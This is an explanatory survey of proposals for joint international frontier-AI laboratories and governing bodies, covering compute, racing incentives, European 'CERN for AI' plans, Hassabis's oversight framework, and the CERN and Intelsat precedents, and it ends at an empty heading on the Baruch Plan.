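# International AI laboratories and collective decision-making bodies for frontier AI

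## Why governments are asked to develop or govern frontier AI together

Since 2017, researchers, company heads and politicians have proposed that governments work together on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some want several states to fund and run a joint laboratory. Others want an international body that would decide how far and how fast development may go, while others build the systems. By December 2026, no international institution was building or governing AI at the level of the strongest models, which a handful of American and Chinese companies build.

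### What frontier AI is and who builds it

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about law, whereas older systems each did one. "Frontier AI" means the most capable of these models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may no longer count. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, describes how developers make one. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of connected simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors.

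This process, called a training run, starts with pre-training, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a computer verifies as correct.

Computing power, or "compute", is the hardware capacity needed for frontier AI. People count it in chips, chip-hours or FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, found that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimated that the largest training run then known, for the model Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 trillion trillion operations.

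Some rules already attach duties to training runs above a "compute threshold", a set number of computing operations (FLOP). Several of the international proposals would require permission to exceed such a threshold or forbid it. These thresholds don't count the compute a model uses to answer questions, and developers now get much of their improvement by increasing that compute so the model can write out long chains of reasoning first.

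A training run produces weights, a large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file can run the model, and a developer who publishes it cannot take it back. Data and algorithms are also easy to copy, but chips are easier to control. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that large clusters of chips are hard to hide because they use so much electricity, that sellers can refuse to supply a buyer, that the quantity of chips can be measured, and that a few firms dominate key steps of production. Schemes to limit AI therefore usually begin with chips, and schemes to share AI have to guard against theft of the weights.

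Few companies develop frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a count of "notable" models from 2024, in which the United States produced 64.5% and China 24.2%. The hardware is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI processor, at the end of 2025. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, though the figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. The other three companies in the estimate, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, are also American. A million H100s could carry out dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

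Chinese companies face a tighter limit on computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One data centre is weak evidence about a whole country, but it gives some idea of the gap.

### Four problems

Supporters of international institutions have four complaints about this state of affairs, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

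One reason is that competition discourages AI companies from spending time on safety. A company that holds a model back for another month of testing loses customers, while much of the benefit goes to people who never bought anything from it but would have been harmed. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an ordinary market failure and add that states can face the same problem, because a government may hesitate to slow its own developers if it believes that rival governments will not slow theirs. Three years earlier, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) noted in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that opponents of regulation were appealing to national competitiveness.

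The incentive to compromise on safety is clear, but how much it reduces safety is harder to say. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing serious risks in 2025, most of them without being legally required to, and there is little evidence yet on how well such measures work over time. If the existing companies carry on as before, a joint laboratory would be one more competitor, which weakens the case for it as a solution.

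Concentration of power is a more speculative worry, but a much larger one if it is well founded. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. The first project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) might then pull so far ahead that it became, in effect, a world government. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work as well as skilled humans, though the threshold varies by author. Forethought would rather a coalition of democratic governments controlled that project, under openly provisional rules, than one company or one state.

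This part of the case weakens if several developers stay close together, because no single project would then dominate. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

A milder version of the worry, which doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, is that countries that buy their AI abroad depend on the seller's government. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, complained in December 2026 that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Joint control would not automatically resolve either version. Sastry and colleagues list the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute at all, and a multinational project that came first would hold the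 same power as a national one, though more governments would have a say in its use.

Cost is another reason governments are asked to work together. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, which would take the largest runs past $1 billion by 2027. Staying at the frontier costs even more. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments rather than final training runs, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The European Union's plan of February 2025 set aside €20 billion to equip four shared computing centres, according to The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era*. If the whole Union struggles to match one company's annual spending, Canada and South Korea are unlikely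 to do so alone. The literature calls such countries "middle powers", meaning states other than the United States and China that have significant AI, industrial or diplomatic weight.

Governments may not need to match the leading developers' spending. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. A state content to stay a step behind can therefore spend far less. But distillation requires a stronger model to learn from, so a state cannot use it to take the lead.

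The last complaint is about who makes decisions on frontier AI. Health care, finance and education services that reach billions of people now depend on a small number of models, and a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. The harm may occur in a country that had no part in building the model. That country's officials may also know little about it, because companies keep much of their training data and internal test results private and use more capable models internally than the ones they sell. Ho and colleagues conclude that national regulation may fail to protect people even inside the country that adopts it, because AI products and accidents cross borders.

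Bengio and colleagues also describe drawbacks of international rules. The rules limit national sovereignty, leave countries less room to try different approaches, and can take years to negotiate among governments that want different things. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, but major legislation takes years even in a single country, and a treaty among rivals is unlikely to go faster.

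### Joint labs and deciding bodies

There are two types of proposals. One is for a joint lab, which several governments fund and oversee and which does AI research or trains models itself. An example is Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", a US-led project in which other countries would have real influence over a few decisions. It is named after Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network.

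A decision-making body sets limits, convenes states or authorises development, but does not train models. In an example from Forethought, once AI crossed defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and convene other nations to draft treaties.

Ho and colleagues drew a similar line in 2023, between research and development on one side and rulemaking and enforcement on the other. They rated each function an institution might perform against four goals: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and managing geopolitical risk. Developing frontier AI earned a "maybe" on three of the goals and a "no" on harmonising regulation. Setting safety standards earned a "yes" for safe development, while monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips each earned a "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. These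 ratings are the judgements of eleven authors, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, not experimental results. Still, the pattern makes sense. If racing is the main problem, the remedy has to bind every racer, which a laboratory alone does not do. A rulemaking body does little to address cost, however, since it builds nothing its members could use.

Some proposals combine the families. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that access to a jointly developed model could reward states for accepting common rules. Another proposal, from 2023, went much further and would have given a single international laboratory the sole right to train models above a set limit.

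There are two alternatives to both families. In the first, a single government, most likely the American one, would develop AGI alone or with its own companies. Forethought uses a US-only project as its baseline and argues that the Intelsat plan would carry much less risk of catastrophe. The second is to leave development to private companies and regulate them. This is roughly the present course, although most risk management is still voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

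### How the idea developed

The idea of an international AI laboratory began with a complaint that AI was making too little progress. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had sold an AI start-up to Uber, argued in the *New York Times* in 2017 that university laboratories were too small for the hard problems and corporate ones were too busy with advertising and content filters. He envied CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and wanted an international mission to teach machines to read, with the results as a public good. The largest "open" effort he could find was OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff.

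Private companies have since done much of what Marcus thought they would not. Their models hold fluent conversations in many languages and pass professional exams in law and medicine. Others have continued to make his comparison with CERN, and have given new reasons for it. A survey of EU policy by Stix (2021) lists a "CERN for AI" as one of three proposals for a pan-European laboratory, alongside ELLIS and CLAIRE, two networks of existing research groups. In 2021 Jörg Bienert of the German AI Association used the phrase in an interview with The Decoder, this time because of Europe's dependence on American models.

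Safety became a central concern in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Policymakers, technologists and academics began to call for specific international institutions, and the paper by Ho and colleagues was one of several such works that year. In November, governments met at Bletchley Park and commissioned the scientific assessment that Bengio now chairs. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate advisers to the assessment, which makes no policy recommendations. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues included a "joint AI megaproject" among the ways policymakers could steer computing power.

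Governments soon adopted the comparison to CERN for their own purposes. "We want to replicate the success of CERN in Geneva," von der Leyen said in Paris in February 2025, as she announced €200 billion of AI investment. When a reporter asked whether Switzerland, CERN's host, could take part, the European Commission replied that the initiative was normally aimed at EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

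In 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an openly available frontier model in all 24 official EU languages, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reported. On December 2, 2026, seven European states launched a joint non-profit research laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Cost and dependence on foreign suppliers explain these steps far better than any wish to slow the technology down. "We want to win this race," French President Emmanuel Macron said at the close of a Paris conference that month.

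## What a joint lab would do

People who call for a "CERN for AI" often want quite different institutions. Marcus wanted a laboratory that would teach machines to read. Von der Leyen applied the comparison to AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres, as Swissinfo reported. Others have in mind a project that would build AGI itself. RAND, an American think tank, reviewed the competing descriptions in *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) and found no consistent view of the body's form, function or purpose.

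Sorting the proposals by purpose makes them easier to compare, because a lab's purpose determines what it needs and who benefits.

| Mandate | What goes in | What comes out | Main users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Safety researchers, compute, access to companies' models | Tests, auditing tools, methods for making models reliable | Developers, regulators, other researchers |
| Training frontier models | Chips and engineers on the scale of the largest companies, tight security | A frontier model and its weights | Member governments and anyone they license |
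| AI for public goods | Pooled public money, existing models, scientific data | Affordable access, tools in neglected languages, models for science | Poorer countries, scientists |
| Shared computing | Data centres and the staff to run them | Computing time | Researchers and firms with projects of their own |
| Regional independence | A region's researchers, compute, public and private money | Home-grown models, start-ups, licence income | Members' companies and public services |

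A single institution could have several of these mandates, and some of the European plans combine at least two. But each mandate has its own weaknesses.

### Safety research

A safety lab would study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, leaving others to build more capable ones. Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modeled on CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have ample compute, its own engineers, and access to advanced models under agreements with the companies that make them. Leading researchers would look for dangerous capabilities, develop training methods that reduce them, and design safeguards for models already in use, such as monitoring and plans for responding to accidents. Because views of the risk differ around the world, Ho and colleagues expected the American and British governments to start the project with AI companies and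 civil society groups. Other countries would join later so that the findings would be taken seriously everywhere.

Much of the output would be public goods, which companies have little reason to pay for because anyone can use them once they exist. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, gave examples in 2024: standard tests of model robustness, auditing tools, and datasets for assessing harmful bias. Regulators could use them to check companies' assurances, and developers could use them to find faults before release.

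The main difficulty is getting access to the most capable models, which the lab would want to study but probably wouldn't own. It would depend on companies to provide them, and companies have good reason to refuse. Outside researchers might copy a model's weights, clone it by distillation, or learn enough about its design to build something similar. Any of these would hurt the developer's business, and a leak could also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

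Not all safety research needs that much access. Ho and colleagues point out that researchers can develop tests or red-team a model (attack it to find its weaknesses) just by sending it questions through the developer's service. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a network's internal parts compute, requires the weights, but it may not require those of the newest and most sensitive models. Some developers publish their weights, and a lab could study those models without asking permission.

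A joint lab would still need access to the most important models, including those that companies haven't released. Leading companies have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubted that these voluntary commitments would mean much without legal requirements. It compared AI with aerospace, where firms have to share information to meet safety rules. Without a similar requirement, AI companies would decide what the lab could examine.

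Even a lab with full access might take safety researchers away from where they do the most good. Ho and colleagues described safety talent as very scarce in 2023 and worried that researchers who left the companies would understand the systems less well and leave too little expertise behind. Joint appointments would help, but Ho and colleagues were ultimately unsure whether a separate project was the most effective way to do this research.

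One way round both problems is to study the companies and governments instead of the models. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* proposes an institute of about fourteen resident scholars who would need no access to proprietary models. Its precedent is RAND's research on nuclear strategy, which over some fifteen years gave governments concepts such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Such an institute would be cheap and quick to set up, but it couldn't determine whether a particular model was safe.

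Published safety research may also make AI more capable. Rewarding a model for answers that people prefer began partly as a way to make AI do what its users intend, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. A lab that published every such method would give careless developers the same access as careful ones. Ho and colleagues suggest publishing the safety findings while members collectively own, or cheaply license, innovations with commercial value. That is hard to do when the same technique is both a safety finding and a commercial innovation. Publishing such techniques would probably speed up AI progress only slightly, given how much companies already spend on similar work, and it would reach developers who would never have done the research themselves. A cautious lab could still begin with tests for dangerous capabilities, which give competitors less to build on.

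### Training frontier models

The most ambitious mandate for a joint lab is to build the leading models. The lab would need the resources of a frontier company and enough security to prevent theft of the weights, and its members would have to agree on who may use the models. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" is one such proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes another, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, alongside regulation and inspection.

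Belfield argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one led by a technology company or a single state. Access to advanced chips would give governments a reason to join. But most of these advantages depend on the joint project replacing other projects instead of competing with them.

A joint lab could make the AI race worse by adding a competitor. Ho and colleagues speculate that it might instead ease the race, because a state that fell behind would have less to fear if a neutral coalition had strong technology of its own. But only a strong coalition would have this effect, and a strong coalition would also push the leaders to hurry. A lab that stayed well behind wouldn't alarm anyone, but it would give its members little that they couldn't buy or download.

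Merging the existing projects would avoid this. Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, compares AI development to construction, where people working together can put up a better and safer building than they could separately. He concedes that the biggest obstacle to support is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. The alternative to a voluntary merger is to ban everyone else from training such models, which has its own problems.

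### Public goods and shared computing

The other laboratory that Ho and colleagues propose, the Frontier AI Collaborative, is for people whom commercial AI serves badly. Companies may build models that work poorly in some languages, charge more than poor countries can pay, or refuse the deep access that local developers need. The Collaborative would pool money from governments and development programmes, which it could use to buy access to existing models, pay companies to develop suitable ones, or build its own. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, similarly negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. "Laboratory" is a loose description of the Collaborative because it might never train a frontier model.

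Ho and colleagues doubted the Collaborative's value as development aid. Access alone does little for a country that lacks the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use AI, and the same money might achieve more through other programmes. They also saw a conflict between spreading a general-purpose technology and keeping it away from people who would misuse it. For example, they hoped that a Collaborative with strong models could help defenders repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers exploited them, but a model that can find those weaknesses can also help attackers. They proposed a clear mandate, tight control of the model weights and perhaps the exclusion of states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, though each of these would leave fewer people with access.

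Scientists are easier to serve than the general public. In October 2026 CERN itself agreed to develop a model with the French company Mistral. *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*, by Leo Marchandon, reported that the model will learn from billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text, and that the partners want it to replace some of the algorithms that now identify particles. Mistral gains access to one of the world's largest scientific datasets, and CERN wants the whole physics community to share the benefits. The partners gave no budget or timetable. Still, the arrangement avoids the Collaborative's main difficulties, because the users already have the skills, the model would be of little use to a criminal, and CERN has data that Mistral wants. A government offering a general-purpose model to the public would lack these advantages.

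Shared computing is closer to what CERN has always done: run machines too expensive for any one country and let scientists from many countries use them. The European Union's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has mainly served medicine, physics, materials science and earth science, according to *Compute for Good*, and European leaders have since decided to turn part of it towards AI. Users bring their own projects and take away their own results, which helps people who lack the chips to pursue their ideas. But running a data centre doesn't involve setting a research agenda, so it does nothing for safety unless someone reserves time for safety work.

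A network of existing institutes requires even less from governments. A 2026 call for proposals under the EU's research programme, listed by Ideal-ist, invited leading research institutes to develop basic AI science together as a distributed "European AI Institute". The project must also look for other laboratories and experts to work with in its first year. Critics in Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argue that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of CERN, which twelve countries created through a binding treaty. They have a point about the name, but a treaty matters more for some mandates than for others. Governments can share computers without one, but few would commit billions and their best researchers to a frontier project on looser terms.

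### Regional independence

A lab for regional independence might train the same models as a joint frontier project, but its members would judge it by whether they could do without foreign suppliers. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The *Blueprint* proposes that "bridge powers", much the same countries as the middle powers, develop advanced AI together. Public AI (2025) proposes a similar "Airbus for AI", named after the European aircraft maker. It would be a public-private frontier lab involving several countries, with open infrastructure.

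The European version is the most detailed. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* describes a lab that would give top researchers first-rate resources and the freedom to choose their own work, to build AI that people can trust. The Centre's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* lists expected outputs ranging from basic research to large models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Companies could adapt these models to their own needs, and members would receive dividends from the ones that made money.

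The dividends are in tension with the plan's safety aims. Centre for Future Generations argues that making frontier AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem, and that Europe cannot rely on foreign, profit-driven companies to solve it. But a lab that has to earn revenue is under some of the same pressure. Supporters could answer that the lab would sell reliability. According to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, high-value industries want control over AI tools and confidence in them before using them widely, and countries with strong data protection and courts could act as trusted brokers. If customers will pay for reliability, the lab's commercial and safety aims are compatible. But American companies can see that demand too, and they have far more compute to meet it.

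### How to compare them

RAND researchers reviewed CERN's history, developed five concepts for a joint lab from other scholars' descriptions, and proposed assessing each with Porter's five forces. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School devised this framework in 1979 to explain why some industries are more profitable than others. The forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new ones, the availability of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers. Where these forces are strong, a firm keeps little of the value it creates. RAND recommends using the framework to find out which concept might deliver the most value and what coordination problems its founders would have to overcome.

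Under Porter's five forces, the prospects for a lab that trains frontier models look discouraging. Its rivals are some of the richest companies in the world, a few firms control the supply of advanced chips, and customers can switch to another model or download a free one. A safety lab has fewer rivals because public tests make little money, but its most important suppliers are the companies it wants to examine. Porter's framework doesn't fit a public institution perfectly, because it is about how firms keep the value they create, and a public lab may do best by giving that value away.

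### Research or enforcement

All of these labs would produce research, models or computing time, but none could order a company to stop. If the main danger comes from developers who neglect precautions they already know about, more research won't remove it. A new lab could even do harm by using up money and political attention needed for binding rules. Chatham House warned that a focus on technical fixes might distract from regulation, accountability and public engagement, and that some risks appear only once people are using a product.

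This objection is strongest against the kind of lab governments are most likely to build, a new institution that tries to catch up with the leading companies. Such a lab would do little to slow those companies down. A pause combined with a merger of the existing companies would do much more for safety, but no government is close to arranging one.

The best reply is that enforcement needs research. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier describes a cycle in which studies of risk lead to recommendations, regulation puts them into practice, and governments then fund research into whatever remains unresolved. He concludes that an international body would do this research better than a national or local one. His argument is convincing where regulators don't know what to require, since a law requiring safety tests achieves little if nobody has a reliable one, but less convincing where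 the knowledge exists and nobody acts on it. The cycle also takes time, so if the most dangerous systems are only a few years away, governments may have to set limits first and improve them later.

Governments could in principle both set up a joint lab and regulate AI companies, and Chatham House saw a joint lab as an addition to regulation. In practice, governments would find it much easier to announce a lab than a limit on what companies may build.

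### Hassabis and the final steps to AGI

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, has supported both a joint lab and a decision-making body. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models if all the other big AI companies were willing. He said, "I think so." He then described an international equivalent of CERN whose members would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", as quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Philosophers, social scientists and economists would help work out what people wanted from the technology.

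Hassabis said that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards, and he called international cooperation "a little bit tricky at the moment". The journalist Robert Wright wrote in his newsletter that the promise was easy to make because nobody expected every competitor to accept the condition.

Speed is another problem. Hassabis told the journalist Cleo Abram that a "CERN-like effort" might take a decade or two longer and that the stakes justified the delay, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis wanted to keep AI in the lab longer*. In the meantime, specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would have produced medicines and new materials. But by October 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's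 *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. If he is right, governments would have to set up the joint final phase almost immediately.

Hassabis's detailed proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), was for a decision-making body. He proposed that the United States start by creating a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts. Companies would submit models for review for up to 30 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), and in a serious situation the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs. Cyprus Mail's *From Famagusta roots to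 AI's top table* (2026) reported in August, after Hassabis had given up the chief executive's job, that he had compared the body's eventual international role to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency in talks with other AI leaders.

Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful", and Elon Musk thought it was a good place to start the discussion. The plan would require much less of them than a merger would.

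## Three precedents: CERN, Intelsat and the Baruch Plan

Hassabis modeled his proposal for the last steps to AGI on CERN, and Forethought named its plan after Intelsat. The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946, is a precedent for the stricter proposals, in which one international body would control a dangerous technology and punish anyone who developed it outside the rules. In all three cases, the United States was ahead of its partners when the talks began. CERN and Intelsat were established and achieved most of what their founders wanted. The Baruch Plan, the only one of the three meant to stop countries from building a weapon, never took effect.

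| | CERN | Intelsat | Baruch Plan | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial value | Slight | High | Unclear in 1946 | Very high |
| Secrecy | Open publication | Technical data open to members | Basic science public, bomb-making secret | Leading companies' methods mostly private, some weights public |
| Who was ahead | American laboratories | The US government and American companies | The US government | American companies, with Chinese ones behind |
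| How visible a violation is | Nothing to violate | Very: launches and ground stations | Partly: mines and large plants | Data centres are visible, what they compute isn't |
| Pace of change | One machine serves for decades | One choice of orbit serves for decades | First atomic bomb to hydrogen bomb in seven years | Better models every few months |

### CERN

After the Second World War, European physicists wanted accelerators, machines that drive particles to very high speeds so that researchers can study their collisions. The United States was building them, and European scientists were moving there. According to CERN, its founders hoped that pooling several countries' money would get them similar machines and stem the loss of scientists.

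The French physicist Louis de Broglie made the first official proposal for what became CERN at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. In June 1950 the American Nobel laureate Isidor Rabi put a resolution to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, authorising it to help set up regional research laboratories. Governments meeting in Paris in December 1951 adopted the first resolution on a European Council for Nuclear Research. Two months later eleven countries agreed to establish a provisional council, as CERN's *1954* recounts.

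The council made its main technical decision before it had a permanent treaty. In Amsterdam in October 1952 it chose Geneva as the site and decided to build a proton synchrotron, a ring-shaped accelerator, with an energy of 25 to 30 billion electronvolts. Few if any members could comfortably have paid for it alone. Geneva's voters approved the site in a referendum in June 1953, the founders drew up a convention that summer, and CERN formally came into being on 29 September 1954 with twelve member states.

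The CERN convention, reprinted in Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, confines the organisation to fundamental research, excludes work for military requirements, and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Governments therefore had no profits to divide or secrets to guard, which removed most of what they might have fought over. This probably made it easier to recruit members that included West Germany (nine years after the war), communist Yugoslavia, and neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The laboratory is still running more than seventy years later.

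AI research involves the same expense and competition for talent, and its researchers also tend to go where the best machines are. CERN is therefore a sensible precedent for shared computing and openly published safety research.

CERN's convention, which requires the organization to publish its results and bars it from military work, is a poor guide for a laboratory that trains frontier models. CERN's best-known invention, the World Wide Web, had enormous commercial value, and in 1993 CERN put the software into the public domain. Governments that expect dividends from a joint AI lab would be unlikely to agree to that, and publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless. A frontier lab would therefore have to drop the publication clause. It would also struggle to keep the military clause, because a model that can find weaknesses in software is useful to an army whatever its makers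 intended. Without those two clauses, the founders would have to settle questions of ownership and access that CERN's founders could avoid.

CERN's pace would also be a problem. Its members chose their machine in 1952 and switched it on in 1959. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, as it has recently, the largest runs would become about 78,000 times bigger in seven years. The paperwork alone took nearly five years from de Broglie's proposal, longer than the two to three years in which Hassabis expects AGI. CERN also forbade nothing, so its history doesn't show how to catch a country that breaks the rules.

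### Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, ran communications satellites, a technology that governments cared about and customers paid for. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that this makes it an overlooked precedent, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commercial purposes and not for science or war.

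Intelsat grew out of the space race. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first man in space in April 1961. Two days after that flight, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win. He accepted a report that recommended a Moon landing and a worldwide system of communications satellites, a field in which America already led. Officials hoped that a network reaching poor countries would spread American culture and keep those countries from becoming communist.

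AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, had already told regulators in 1960 that it was planning its own satellite network. The satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so the system would have needed many of them, as well as expensive ground stations. Most of the paying traffic ran between America and Europe, so the company had little reason to serve anywhere else. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one spot on the Earth. They work with simpler ground stations, which suited poor countries and the American armed forces.

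American officials disagreed about who should own the system. The Defense Department wanted private ownership because it feared that legislation would take too long. The State Department thought public ownership would look better abroad, and the Justice Department worried about monopoly. The Communications Satellite Act of August 1962 settled on a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), and required it to work with other nations to set up a global system. Telecommunications carriers held half the shares and the general public the other half, and the president appointed three of the fifteen directors. COMSAT raised $200 million, about $2 billion in today's money, by selling its shares.

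Washington had made this commitment without consulting any other country, and it could have built the system alone. It avoided the United Nations, where it expected the Soviet Union to cause delay and developing countries to insist on one vote per nation. It negotiated instead with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and settled for the best terms they could get.

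The parties signed interim agreements in August 1964, two years after the Act. Members invested capital and paid for their use of the system. In exchange they received satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and contracts for their companies where price and quality were competitive. The United States held a majority of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. COMSAT managed the system and put the technical work out to competitive tender. The first satellite, Early Bird, went up in April 1965, and Intelsat reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing.

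The United States had obtained these favourable terms by promising to renegotiate them. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. COMSAT lost management of the system in a transition that lasted until 1979, and the American share of the votes shrank. Members could set up separate regional systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out.

The Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 and stayed small. Intelsat's serious competition came from domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. It forced Intelsat to cut prices in rich countries, and because Intelsat's rules forbade price discrimination, poor countries paid the lower prices too. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less reason to court those countries. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

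### How far satellites resemble AGI

Forethought calls Intelsat a proof of concept that several governments can jointly build a technology of commercial and strategic importance and get what they wanted from it. Intelsat covered the globe five years after its founding and kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade. But its members never had to decide whether a satellite was too dangerous to launch, so its success is little evidence of whether governments can agree to hold back a dangerous technology.

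Forethought lists four differences between satellites and AGI. The first is the size of the benefits. It puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, and AGI could be worth far more. Forethought expects this to make agreement easier, since even a small share would be valuable. That explains why allies would join, but it is less clear why the United States would share, since it gives up more when the benefits are larger. Forethought replies that a partnership would bring allied talent, money and legitimacy, and that sharing widely, including with non-members, would reduce inequality and the risk of conflict.

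AGI's military importance is a harder problem. Armed forces also used satellites, but they built their own classified systems and left the commercial one to Intelsat. American export rules still made it difficult for Intelsat to get technical information from the military programmes. AGI could help with intelligence analysis, cyberattacks, drone control and weapons research, and a harmless commercial version would be hard to separate out. Forethought thinks a project would still be feasible if it were limited to a few close allies, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), or if AI could reliably monitor how members used the technology.

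Governments also knew satellites much better than they know AI. The American government had developed much of the early technology and owned the rockets, and governments had treated communications networks as strategic assets for at least half a century. Private companies lead AI development and own nearly all the chips. Forethought expects governments to become more involved but can't say how soon. Private control may be the most serious difference, because the AI companies already have products, customers and data centres to defend. When Congress set up COMSAT in 1962, AT&T had research and a plan, but no company had a working network.

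The last difference is how much the United States needs its allies. For satellites it needed their agreement on radio frequencies and ground stations, but no foreign technology. For AI it relies on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the most advanced chips, and on ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print them. This gives allies more leverage and the United States more reason to bargain. It could also slow the talks, since Intelsat came together quickly partly because the Europeans had so little leverage.

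Forethought doesn't think these differences undermine Intelsat as a model. But it takes no position on whether an international AGI project is desirable, or whether Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb.

Intelsat's two-step agreement may be harder to copy than Forethought's list suggests. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could accept poor terms and wait until they had more bargaining power. Forethought recognises that the United States might refuse such a deal if it expected its lead in AI to grow. Allies would also have reason to refuse, because if the first project to reach AGI pulled far ahead, a promise to renegotiate would depend entirely on the leader's goodwill.

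Intelsat's rivals were also easy to spot, because a competing network needed rocket launches, radio frequencies and ground stations in other countries, which no one could hide, whereas a competing AI project could look like any other large data centre. Satellite technology also allowed time for slow diplomacy. Once Intelsat had chosen its orbit, its members could spend four years renegotiating the other terms without falling behind.

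### The Baruch Plan

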